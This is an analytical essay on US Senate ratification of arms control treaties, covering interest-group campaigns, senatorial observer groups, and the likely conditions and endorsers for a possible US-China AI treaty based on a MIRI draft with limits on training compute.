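The most obvious help a group can give a senator is information. Few senators know what an inspector could learn by walking through a chemical plant, but the plant's owner does. A group can also protect a senator at home, where he can answer a charge of weakness by pointing to support from retired generals or his state's newspapers. Groups can also threaten senators. After Lott voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conservative activist Paul Weyrich told him in an open letter that talk radio would end his hopes of becoming president. Another conservative group made buttons that read "Lott for Sale," according to *The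 Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini 1997).

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best case for studying such campaigns, because chemical companies lobbied for it even though it would send inspectors into their own plants.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspection

The chemical industry opposed the Geneva Protocol in 1925. By 1989, when governments and companies met in Canberra to discuss a ban on chemical weapons, the industry worldwide fully supported one, according to IDSA (2012), an Indian defense institute.

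In the United States the chemical industry worked mainly through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Its president, Frederick Webber, testified on 15 April 1997 that the association had worked on the treaty for close to twenty years and had at first shared many of the critics' worries, especially about trade secrets (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Its members helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, then tested them repeatedly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration revised its reporting forms after companies commented on them.

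Biden told the same hearing that the industry's help was the reason the treaty had thresholds and exemptions that spared most businesses. He gave these figures:

| Chemicals | Who must report | American sites or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 sites |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above one ton | Fewer than 35 sites |
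| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 sites |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

Oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics makers were exempt. About 90 percent of the companies with any obligations under the treaty only had to fill in a short form.

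The companies also stood to lose business if the Senate rejected the Convention, because its members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American negotiators had insisted on this penalty under Reagan and Bush, presumably with other countries in mind. The $600 million in lost sales that Wellstone mentioned was Albright's estimate for a single year, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). That was only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, but it would have hurt the companies that exported those chemicals. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned of "hundreds of millions" in lost sales and thousands of lost jobs.

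The association sometimes argued on grounds other than self-interest. On 15 April, 41 of its directors and officers argued in a letter to Lott that the treaty required other nations to do what the United States was already doing. The letter did not mention sales.

This was prudent because opponents were questioning the industry's motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the committee that such charges were "shameful" and objected to the magazine publisher Steve Forbes's remark about "blood money."

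### The companies that disagreed

Helms pointed out that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. Biden put the number affected at about 2,000. Helms also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who argued that large companies cope well with regulation and that regulation protects them from smaller competitors. Webber answered that a third of his association's members had sales below $100 million.

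The United States Business and Industrial Council, which represented more than 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, opposed the treaty. Its president, Kevin Kearns, said an inspection could cost a company from $10,000 to $500,000.

Wayne Spears owned a company that made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people. He had learned of the treaty from an Idaho senator. He told the committee that he had written more than 10,000 letters against it and had put off an expansion because of the uncertainty. After Spears left, Biden said that the company would face no inspections at all.

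Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made a better case. He supported the treaty's aim and thought the paperwork manageable. But Dixie made specialty chemicals in small batches, and its business depended on methods it had developed itself. An inspector watching a reactor could note the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. Makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene had less to fear, because anyone could buy a license for their methods.

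William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, replied that plants like Dixie's would face no inspections for at least three years. After that, Biden said, inspectors could visit only 20 such American sites a year. Reinsch added that the government would first negotiate an agreement on what inspectors could see. Johnson could reasonably find these assurances incomplete, since they made a loss of secrets unlikely but did not rule it out.

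His worry doesn't seem to have been widespread among small chemical firms. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 or so members were typically small businesses, supported ratification. The National Federation of Independent Business now believed the treaty would not affect its members, so it denied a claim made in the Senate that it was opposed. Executives could disagree even within one company. A witness submitted a letter of concern from the president of Sterling Chemicals, and Webber replied that another Sterling executive had signed his board's letter the day before.

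### From the 1996 defeat to the 1997 campaign

The industry's support had not been enough in 1996. That summer Frank Gaffney's Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank, repeatedly faxed attacks on the treaty to Senate offices and reporters. Many Republican staff members accepted the claims in these faxes without question, according to Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, who co-wrote *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification*. In July, aides to Helms and Lott lectured industry representatives for an hour on how the treaty would damage their businesses. By late August, in an election year, some Republican aides were refusing to meet the industry's lobbyists.

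Supporters organized better after Clinton withdrew the treaty that September. The Stimson Center, by its own account (2022), had long worked with industry to build support for the Convention. It now housed the Poison Gas Task Force, a group of more than twenty organizations led by John Parachini. Tax law restricted lobbying by charities, so the task force concentrated on public education, while registered lobbyists and the chemical companies held their own meetings.

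Krepon wrote that the treaty's supporters often felt "outspent" by its opponents, but they produced a great deal in four months:

- A news service sent more than 800 information packets to editorial writers. In all, 102 newspapers published 171 editorials for the treaty, and nine published 17 against it.
- The task force sent 18 faxes to about 700 offices, while Gaffney sent 26.
- Treaty supporters appeared on at least 72 talk radio shows.
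- More than 30,000 customers of a politically liberal telephone company sent messages to the Senate.

The task force also paid for a poll of 1,000 adults, of whom 84 percent supported the treaty and 13 percent opposed it. It had a Democratic polling firm work with a Republican one that had served Reagan, so that Republicans could not easily dismiss the result. Lugar released the figures. Self-described conservative Republicans preferred, by two to one, a Senate candidate who favored such a treaty. Parachini heard that Helms had dropped some of his demands because of the poll.

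Business Executives for National Security, a group of business leaders interested in defense, recruited retired officers. Its president, Thomas McInerney, was a retired Air Force general who could call on former colleagues. In April 1997, 17 former senior commanders signed a letter supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), according to *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997). Two of them, General Merrill McPeak and Admiral Wesley McDonald, had signed a letter against it seven months earlier.

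Veterans' organizations had their own reason to care about the treaty, because many veterans of the 1991 Gulf War suspected that toxic chemicals had made them ill. The supporters Wellstone listed in the Congressional Record included the Veterans of Foreign Wars, Vietnam Veterans of America, AMVETS, the Reserve Officers Association and Jewish War Veterans. Military opponents of the treaty were mostly individuals, such as the retired officers who had signed the 1996 letter.

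Some environmental groups had threatened to oppose the Convention because the Army planned to burn its stockpile. Paul Walker of Global Green, an environmental group, persuaded several to endorse it anyway. The White House separately negotiated Condition 27 of the resolution with Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky. The condition, on other ways of destroying the weapons, dealt with the same problem the groups had raised but required nothing of the treaty's other members.

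### Whether the campaign moved votes

Smithson and Parachini worked on this campaign and had reason to think well of it, but both gave other people most of the credit for the final votes. Smithson put Lugar and McCain first, and thought the chemical lobby had mainly stopped opponents from frightening more senators into voting no. That is plausible but hard to test, because the industry held the same position in 1996, when the treaty lacked the votes, and in 1997, when it passed. By 1997 the presidential election was also over and the treaty had a firm deadline.

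Two days before the vote, after months of editorials and faxes, supporters could count on only 56 senators. Almost 20 Republicans, enough to decide the outcome, had not declared themselves. The treaty got 74 votes. Dole's endorsement, Clinton's letter to Lott and Lott's own announcement all came in those last two days. Parachini wrote that numerous Republicans were waiting for Lott, but Smithson thought Lott had little influence, and several senators said he had not lobbied them.

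Newspaper support could also fail to win a senator's vote. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, voted no after the news service sent him 13 editorials from eight papers in his state and told him that no Florida paper opposed the treaty.

The 1998 elections don't seem to have pushed many Republicans to support the treaty either, even though 84 percent of the public favored it. Of the 16 Republicans up for re-election that year, ten voted against it, compared with 16 of the other 39. Those up for re-election may have been more conservative, or more worried about primary voters than about the general electorate.

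The campaign probably had more effect on the White House. As late as early March, some of Clinton's political advisers doubted that the treaty was worth his time. Parachini argues that the poll and editorials helped convince them that it could benefit the president. Clinton then worked on the treaty himself and made the concessions that brought it to a vote. According to Judiciary Committee staff, a letter from legal scholars also prevented a delay in the Senate by dissuading Helms from holding more hearings on whether the treaty was constitutional.

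### SALT II, the test ban and New START

Opponents of SALT II had the stronger outside campaign in 1979. The Committee on the Present Danger, which Paul Nitze and other hawks from both parties founded in 1976, argued that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States and that the treaty would help it. Opponents seem to have had more money than supporters, but Nitze's support probably mattered more. He had helped negotiate SALT I, so a senator could cite him without appearing to oppose all arms control.

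The Senate never voted on SALT II, so no roll call shows how many senators the committee influenced. Reagan sat on its board, which linked it to the coming election. Republicans who wanted to run against him for the nomination, as Howard Baker did, had little to gain by defending the treaty. In 1997, Gaffney told Republicans that opposing the Chemical Weapons Convention could help a future candidate the way opposing the Panama Canal treaties had helped Reagan.

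Later in 1997 Parachini compared the Convention with the Comprehensive Test Ban and noted that the test ban had no industry with a comparable stake in it and no deadline that would penalize American companies. He hoped the weapons laboratories might take the chemical industry's place, since they were receiving billions of dollars for stockpile stewardship. Their directors instead expressed doubts when they testified to the Senate in October 1999.

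Parachini also expected the test ban's popularity to make Republicans careful in the 1998 elections. The party held 55 Senate seats before and after those elections, and only four Republicans voted for the treaty in 1999. Once Lott scheduled that vote, supporters had no time for a campaign like the one in 1997, which had taken four months to fill the editorial pages.

New START's supporters aimed their campaign mostly at senators. *New START*, a page by the American Security Project, which campaigned for the treaty, lists a letter from former commanders of American nuclear forces and one from the US-Russia Business Council to Kyl. The Catholic bishops also urged senators to approve the treaty. These endorsements helped protect Republicans who backed the treaty from charges of weakness and appealed to religious voters, but there is little sign that voters were paying attention.

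Pew found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, which is consistent with 84 percent supporting the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. People who know nothing about a treaty can approve of it when a pollster describes it, but they are unlikely to punish a senator for voting against it. The Republicans who explained their votes for New START cited former secretaries of state and the military, whose support would have mattered even without public polling.

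### When companies take part

Kreps and colleagues claim that few interest groups care about arms control. This holds for nuclear treaties, because a limit on missiles does not regulate private companies' ordinary products. Military contractors may gain from the weapons spending that helps a treaty pass, but they would gain just as much from that spending without the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulated chemicals that companies sold for farming and medicine, and it would have penalized American exporters if the United States had not joined. A treaty that affects commerce in this way will draw companies into the Senate debate, though not all on the same side. Dow and DuPont had helped test or endorse the rules, already faced strict American export controls, and wanted foreign competitors to face similar ones. Dixie Chemical made none of the chemicals on the treaty's three schedules,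 so the trade limits probably mattered little to it, and it would have risked inspection for almost no benefit.

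## Senators at the negotiations

Presidents have hoped that senators who help shape a treaty will later defend it, as chemical companies did in 1997 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection rules they had helped write years earlier. A senator who follows the talks can object while the negotiators can still change the text. After signature, a president can usually offer only conditions, letters and money.

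### From Versailles to SALT II

Woodrow Wilson's experience is the usual warning against leaving senators out of treaty negotiations. He took no senators to Paris to negotiate the Treaty of Versailles, although Republicans had just won control of the Senate. The Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when it fell seven votes short. In 1945, by contrast, the delegation that negotiated the UN Charter included Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican. The Senate approved the charter 89 to 2.

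Wilson heard objections before he signed the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1919 more than a third of the incoming Senate signed a statement against the proposed League of Nations. Wilson returned to Paris and won several changes to the League's rules, including a right to withdraw. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who took over the Foreign Relations Committee that spring, then demanded a list of reservations as well, which Wilson refused.

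Senators have no right to attend negotiations. They need the president's invitation, and he can limit what they see. In a 1936 case, the Supreme Court wrote that the president alone negotiates and that "into the field of negotiations the Senate cannot intrude" (Congressional Research Service, *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, 2001).

The Carter administration let a number of senators serve as advisers to the SALT II delegation, and some visited the talks in Geneva. The administration had hoped that Edward Rowny's seat on the delegation would please Senator Henry Jackson, but the appointment instead gave the treaty's opponents an expert with inside knowledge of the negotiations.

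### The Arms Control Observer Group

By 1985 Nixon, Ford and Carter had each signed a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union that the Senate had not approved. Robert Byrd, then the minority leader, thought the procedure was partly to blame. The Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty, but most senators learned about it only after the negotiators had finished, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*.

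On 3 January 1985 the Senate unanimously passed a resolution by Byrd and Bob Dole, the majority leader. According to a press release in the Dole Archives, it offered Reagan the Senate's support for talks with the Soviet Union, urged him to remain flexible and recommended that a bipartisan group of senators observe the talks. The two leaders appointed ten members the next day, five from each party even though Republicans held the majority. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, was chairman and Sam Nunn was co-chairman. Dole and Byrd were members because of their offices.

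*Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), from Senator Bob Dole's office, lists hawks such as Barry Goldwater and Malcolm Wallop alongside Democrats such as Edward Kennedy and Al Gore. By March, John Warner had replaced Goldwater, and the group's four co-chairmen were Stevens, Nunn, Richard Lugar and Claiborne Pell.

The observers were official members of the American delegation but could not negotiate. Their duties were to advise the American negotiators and report to the Senate on their progress. They could question the negotiators in confidence and meet Soviet delegates informally. In Washington, they and their staff received regular closed briefings, and some staff could read classified papers. Byrd wanted the negotiators to hear senators' reactions "before final decisions on specific issues are made."

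Senators Bob Dole and Robert Byrd led the group to Geneva for the opening of the talks in March 1985. The joint statement in *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks* (1985), from Dole's office, praised Reagan's commitment to arms control and warned the Soviet government that it would have to be "far more forthcoming" about American complaints of treaty violations if it wanted an agreement that the Senate would approve. The warning probably helped Reagan's negotiators, who could cite senators of both parties when they insisted on strict terms.

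Membership still had some prestige four years later. Papers in the Dole Archives (1989) show that nine members wanted to join one trip, enough for Byrd and Stevens to request an airplane. Orrin Hatch of Utah also asked to become a member.

### What the observers did for INF and later treaties

The Federation of American Scientists gives the group some credit for the Senate's lopsided votes for the INF Treaty and START I, but acknowledges that the group's influence is hard to separate from the broad support arms control had in both parties at the time. The Federation wrongly claims that all the group's original members voted for the INF Treaty. Wallop voted no, so the Federation's similar claim about START I deserves caution too.

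The group's leaders also made demands after signature. In May 1988 Byrd, Nunn and Pell, all founding members, helped delay the INF debate because of disputes over inspections and future weapons. Three years of access to the negotiations had not prevented these disputes, though it may have helped the senators notice gaps in the text. Their demands were about the treaty itself rather than money for other weapons, but Reagan still had to bargain with them.

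The observers also followed the talks on conventional forces in Europe, space weapons and chemical weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013). The Senate approved the treaty on conventional forces by 90 to 4, but the Chemical Weapons Convention met much stronger resistance.

One reason may be the delay before the vote. Negotiators finished the Convention in 1992, but the Senate did not vote until April 1997. By then five of the twelve senators who made up the group in March 1985 (Dole, Gore, Nunn, Pell and Wallop) had left the Senate and could no longer use whatever they had learned in Geneva to help Clinton on the floor.

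Serving in the Senate Arms Control Observer Group did not make senators dependable supporters of arms control. The four Republican founders still in the Senate in October 1999, Richard Lugar, Ted Stevens, John Warner and Don Nickles, all voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

That year Trent Lott had the group renamed the National Security Working Group and added talks on missile defense and export controls to its work. The Federation of American Scientists sees this as an attempt to reduce the Senate's attention to arms control. The group did little under George W. Bush, who negotiated few binding agreements. The Senate still approved the Moscow Treaty without opposition.

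### The Working Group and New START

Kyl, as a co-chairman of the Working Group, sought access to the New START talks before they began in earnest. On 1 April 2009 he wrote to Rose Gottemoeller, whom Obama had nominated to a State Department post in which she would lead the negotiations. He reminded her that the group's members could act as "official observers on the United States delegation." The State Department replied the next day, promising regular and complete briefings. Kyl printed both letters with his floor speech *START* (2009).

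Kyl warned in that speech, on 8 June, that the administration was "heading toward a confrontation with the Senate that could easily be avoided." He suggested extending the old START treaty by a year or two, limiting the new treaty to what was necessary, or submitting a new budget request with money for nuclear modernization. Ten months before Obama signed New START, his officials therefore knew what Kyl was likely to want. They later offered the modernization money, but Kyl still voted against the treaty.

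The group met regularly from July 2009, when Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed on the outline of the treaty, until the signing the next April. Senate staff opened the meetings to everyone on the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees, partly to keep Kyl from dominating them. About half attended. John Kerry or Carl Levin always chaired them, ready to answer objections. According to one account in the Federation of American Scientists article, Kyl came to "look for chinks in the arms and attack in front of his colleagues."

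Kyl's staff used a memo to prepare for one of Gottemoeller's briefings in October 2009, and an arms control analyst obtained it the day before she spoke. In Arms Control Wonk's *Dead Hand, START and Strategy Stability* (2009), the analyst, a critic of Kyl's position, treated the memo as evidence that the opposition was not serious.

In November Kyl and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, were the only senators who visited the talks in Geneva. Under the group's rules, they filed a classified report that members and their designated aides could read. On 21 November, in the speech *NSWG Travel* (2009), Kyl told the Senate that he would not discuss the report, then criticized the negotiations at length. He said members of both delegations had told him there had been almost no talk of what would happen to inspections after the old treaty expired on 5 December, which he said "borders on malpractice."

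Two days later he sent a report on the trip to the group's Republican members, and it appeared on *Foreign Policy* magazine's website. Kimball (2009), the head of the Arms Control Association, complained in December that Kyl and others were trying to undermine the treaty before it was finished.

Kyl was right that inspections would lapse, and to prevent this he had proposed a five-year extension, which the old treaty allowed. But in November 2010 he argued for delaying the Senate vote on New START, which would have prolonged the gap in inspections.

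Levin defended the Working Group in March 2013, when Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, tried to cut $700,000 from its budget. He told the Senate that members had asked many questions, received answers and given the administration advice early enough to avoid problems later. The Senate rejected Paul's amendment.

Four of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START belonged to the group: Lugar, Bob Corker, George Voinovich and Thad Cochran. That modest share means little without a count of the Republican members who voted no. Of the four, only Lugar, an observer since 1985, campaigned hard for the treaty. On 17 November 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (2010), he was the only Republican openly calling for a vote that year, with or without a deal with Kyl.

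### Proposals to revive the group

Feinstein and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, co-chaired the Working Group in 2013. That year Rubio blocked Gottemoeller's nomination as under secretary for arms control until it expired. He said he feared that Obama would cut the arsenal without a treaty, bypassing the Senate. Gottemoeller told him that such cuts were "not on the table." Obama nominated her again, and the Senate confirmed her 58 to 42 in March 2014. Bergstrom (2014), in *Rubio vs Gottemoeller*, suspected a partisan motive because Obama had consistently said he would make cuts through negotiated treaties.

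The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposed reviving the Observer Group in March 2013. It argued that the original had worked because no vote was imminent and because senators felt the negotiators took them seriously. It wanted party leaders to choose members who were serious about the process but not "rubber stamps," starting with senators who had shown interest in New START and its conditions.

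Senate leaders revived a similar body for NATO in 2018. But senators have had little to observe in arms control, because the United States and Russia have not concluded another nuclear treaty.

### Why early access doesn't end the bargaining

Consulting a senator early does not settle what he will want in return for his vote because, as Kreps and colleagues point out, he cannot commit to asking for nothing more after signature. By then the president has a signed treaty to lose, so he values the senator's support more.

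The earlier numerical example from their model shows that an early concession may do little to reduce the side payment. The rival insists on an American cut of 0.12, and the endorser wants at least 0.05 in return for supporting it. Suppose early advice leads the negotiators to get the cut down to 0.10, which the endorser could accept without payment. The treaty's value to the president falls only from 0.11 to 0.10, so an endorser who wants as much as he can get can still ask for almost the same payment.

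Senators are not always so grasping. A senator who has praised a draft in public will find it awkward to attack the same terms later, and one who expects to deal with the same officials again has reason to keep his word. The bargain with Lugar in 2010 seems to have worked this way, although he might have supported New START without a seat at the talks. Kyl had avoided committing himself by saying only that he hoped to be able to support the treaty.

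Early access therefore helps a president learn what senators will want, but it doesn't guarantee that they'll accept the treaty. Leaving senators out doesn't remove their demands, as Wilson found, and it lets them complain about the procedure. Kyl did so in June 2009, when he reminded the administration that the Constitution requires the Senate's advice as well as its consent.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also found some benefit in the administration's talks with Kyl. Other Republicans respected his knowledge of nuclear weapons, so the administration could use the talks to show them it was committed to maintaining the arsenal.

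### Which rules seem to matter

The two groups differed in several ways that might explain their results.

| | Observer Group, from 1985 | Working Group, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Party balance | Five members from each party; co-chairmen from both | Co-chairmen from both parties; meetings open to two whole committees |
| Role of party leaders | Dole and Byrd belonged to the group and led its first trip | Kerry or Levin chaired the meetings |
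| Staff | Briefings and, for some, classified papers | Each member's designated aide could read the classified trip report |
| Senators who traveled | Ten due at the opening session | Two in all |
| Time before signature | Almost three years before the INF Treaty | About nine months after the outline agreement |
| President's party | Republican for the INF Treaty and START I | Democratic |

Both groups had co-chairmen from both parties, so shared leadership alone was not enough. The Observer Group's advantage was that the two party leaders had created it together and took part themselves. Dole had traveled to Geneva for a Republican president, so he could hardly dismiss the negotiations as a Democratic project. The difference shown in the last row of the table may therefore matter more than the difference in rules. A Democratic president signed the test ban treaty in 1996, while the Observer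 Group existed, and almost every Republican voted against it.

Staff access has clearer benefits, because aides have more time than senators to learn the details. The press contact for the 1985 trip was Bob Bell, very probably the same Robert Bell who negotiated conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention for Clinton twelve years later. Aides can also use what they learn against a treaty, as the memo for Gottemoeller's briefing showed.

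Confidentiality encourages negotiators to speak frankly, but the evidence that it protects a treaty is weak. The 1985 observers held a press conference in Geneva, where they criticized Moscow and did Reagan no harm. In 2009 Kyl left his classified report out of his speech but still used conversations in Geneva to attack the talks. A stricter rule on documents would not have prevented this, though it might have prevented a leak.

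## What consent to an AI treaty would probably cost

No AI arms control treaty is before the Senate. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, and private researchers have drafted a treaty. The facts about 2026 below come from press reports and official statements. The likely conditions, endorsers, payments and vote totals are inferences from how the Senate treated earlier treaties. These inferences could be badly wrong, as John Parachini's hopes for the test ban were.

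### The position in December 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it for a future system that surpasses humans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

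The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that both men had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the vaguer Chinese version, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI always to remain under human control and did not mention weapons.

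At home, Trump has relied on voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, declaring that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former government negotiator points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that this wording binds nobody. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He also told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

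Some Democratic senators already want an agreement. Seventeen of them asked Trump in September to negotiate one with China that would include "technological verification" of its terms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has called for a "comprehensive treaty" that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*).

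Republicans are divided about AI regulation. John Thune, the majority leader, was working with Democrats in September on a bill against catastrophic risks such as AI-designed biological weapons. John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but another senator objected and blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

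These are proposals for American law, and a senator can want them but still distrust any promise from Beijing. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a June hearing, members of both parties wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

### A notification agreement and a limit on training

The design that would need fewer concessions to win Senate consent would put the subject of the current dialogue into a binding treaty. Each country would report serious AI incidents to the other, share testing methods, and perhaps announce its largest training runs in advance, but neither would accept any limits on AI.

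A president could probably make such an agreement without the Senate, as Kennedy did with the 1963 hotline to Moscow. If senators insisted on a treaty, as Biden and Helms did with the Moscow Treaty in 2002, the president could probably win consent by agreeing to a few annual reports, which is about what Bush agreed to.

Senators would have one serious objection. If an AI agent broke into American banks through a previously unknown software flaw, a prompt warning to Beijing could reveal the flaw before the banks had fixed it. A condition letting the president withhold technical details would meet this objection, but China would then withhold them too.

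The expensive design is a verified limit on training, the computation that sets the numbers inside an AI model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, sets out a treaty with such a limit for many countries to join. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, wrote it. They write that they are not policymakers and that the numbers in their draft are guesses.

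The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The government reports the run in advance, with all the training code; an international agency may monitor it or order a pause |
| Above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's council approves an exception |

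The draft's ceiling is severe. It is a tenth of the threshold in a bill that Sanders introduced, which would pause work on systems above 10²⁵ operations (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

To enforce the treaty, governments would have to gather every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into sites declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach the reporting level and two years to reach the banned level. Inspectors can therefore ignore smaller clusters without much risk. But a university or a medium-sized company can afford a larger cluster, so the treaty would affect many owners who have never built an advanced model.

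### Conditions the Senate would probably attach

The first column below lists provisions of the MIRI draft or matters that any such treaty would have to settle. The conditions in the second column are inferred.

| Provision or matter | Likely condition | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites, and challenge inspections by majority vote of the agency's council | A criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refuses | Condition 28 on the Chemical Weapons Convention |
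| Agency access to training code, data and copies of models | Code and models stay in the United States; it withholds dues if an inspector leaks secrets | The Convention's conditions on samples and leaks |
| Sharing information about suspected violations | No American intelligence goes to the agency until procedures protect its sources | Condition 5 on the Convention |
| Chinese compliance | The president certifies each year that China is complying and that the United States can tell | Conditions 2 and 10 on New START |
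| Limits on governments' own training runs | An understanding that the treaty leaves military use of permitted models alone | The Convention's tear gas condition |
| Changes to the limits by the agency | No lower limit binds the United States without Senate consent | The INF condition; New START's understanding on missile defense |
| Withdrawal | The president consults the Senate before leaving, and prepares to leave if China cheats | Levin's failed 2003 proposal; Clinton's Safeguard F |

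Most of these conditions would bind only the president, so he could accept them without asking China. The condition on code and models would do more damage than it appears to, because if China copied it, the agency could examine Chinese models only on Chinese computers, under Chinese supervision. The same problem arose with chemical samples, but chemists can at least bring their own instruments.

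The hardest demand to meet would be for a Senate vote on changes to the limits. Under the draft, the agency's director can lower a limit at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the 15-member council approves it by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The United States would have a seat but no veto. The Senate could attach a condition instructing the American delegate how to vote, but the condition could not undo a vote the delegate had lost. To protect the Senate's role, the United States would need a reservation or a different text, and other governments might treat either as a killer amendment.

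The drafters have good reason to want a limit that can be changed quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit grows looser every year. The treaty could set a range and let the agency move the limit within it. Senators would then consent once to the lowest limit the agency could impose.

Chinese ratification should cause less trouble than Russian ratification did in 1997, when the Senate struck a condition that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention was useful without Russia, but a limit on American AI training would be much less useful without China, so supporters could accept a rule that neither country is bound until both have ratified.

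Clinton could concede tear gas because it was marginal to a ban on nerve agents, but a military exemption could do more damage to an AI treaty. If armed forces could train models above the limit, both governments could move their largest projects into their defense ministries. The agreement Bessent described restricts the use of AI in war but not the training of models.

Senators would probably also want the president to certify that controls on chip exports to China would continue, much as Clinton had to certify that the Australia Group's controls on chemicals would. China is likely to want the chip controls ended. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and Chinese officials threatened countermeasures. The MIRI draft reserves powerful AI chips for countries that join, and a hostile senator could call that a promise to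 supply Beijing. Helms attacked the Convention's article on chemical trade in the same way.

### Who could vouch for a treaty

Senators cannot judge for themselves whether the United States would detect a secret training run in China, so the most useful endorsement would come from the heads of the intelligence agencies. The agency heads would probably ask for money for satellites, cyber intelligence and research on chips that record what they compute. Even then, they might decline to promise that they could detect violations, as their predecessors did in 1997.

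The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs would want freedom to use permitted models in weapons, and a plan to resume larger training runs quickly if the treaty collapsed. In 1963 the chiefs got a similar promise that the country would stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, but the budget for that soon shrank. They would have more reason to insist on such a plan this time, because a rival that cheated for a few months might gain a lead in AI.

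The national laboratories know how to monitor treaties and keep secrets, and after 1999 their directors' candor would be valuable. But the laboratories would also be subject to the treaty, because stockpile stewardship depends on supercomputers and the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that governments must declare. Russia and China would have permanent seats on the agency's council, so the directors would almost certainly ask to keep its inspectors out of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Senators who had bargained for nuclear modernization would back them.

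AI testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could explain which abilities models gain as training runs grow. They would want staff, money and a legal right to examine models. Their endorsement would carry less weight with Republicans if the president who wanted the treaty had also appointed their director.

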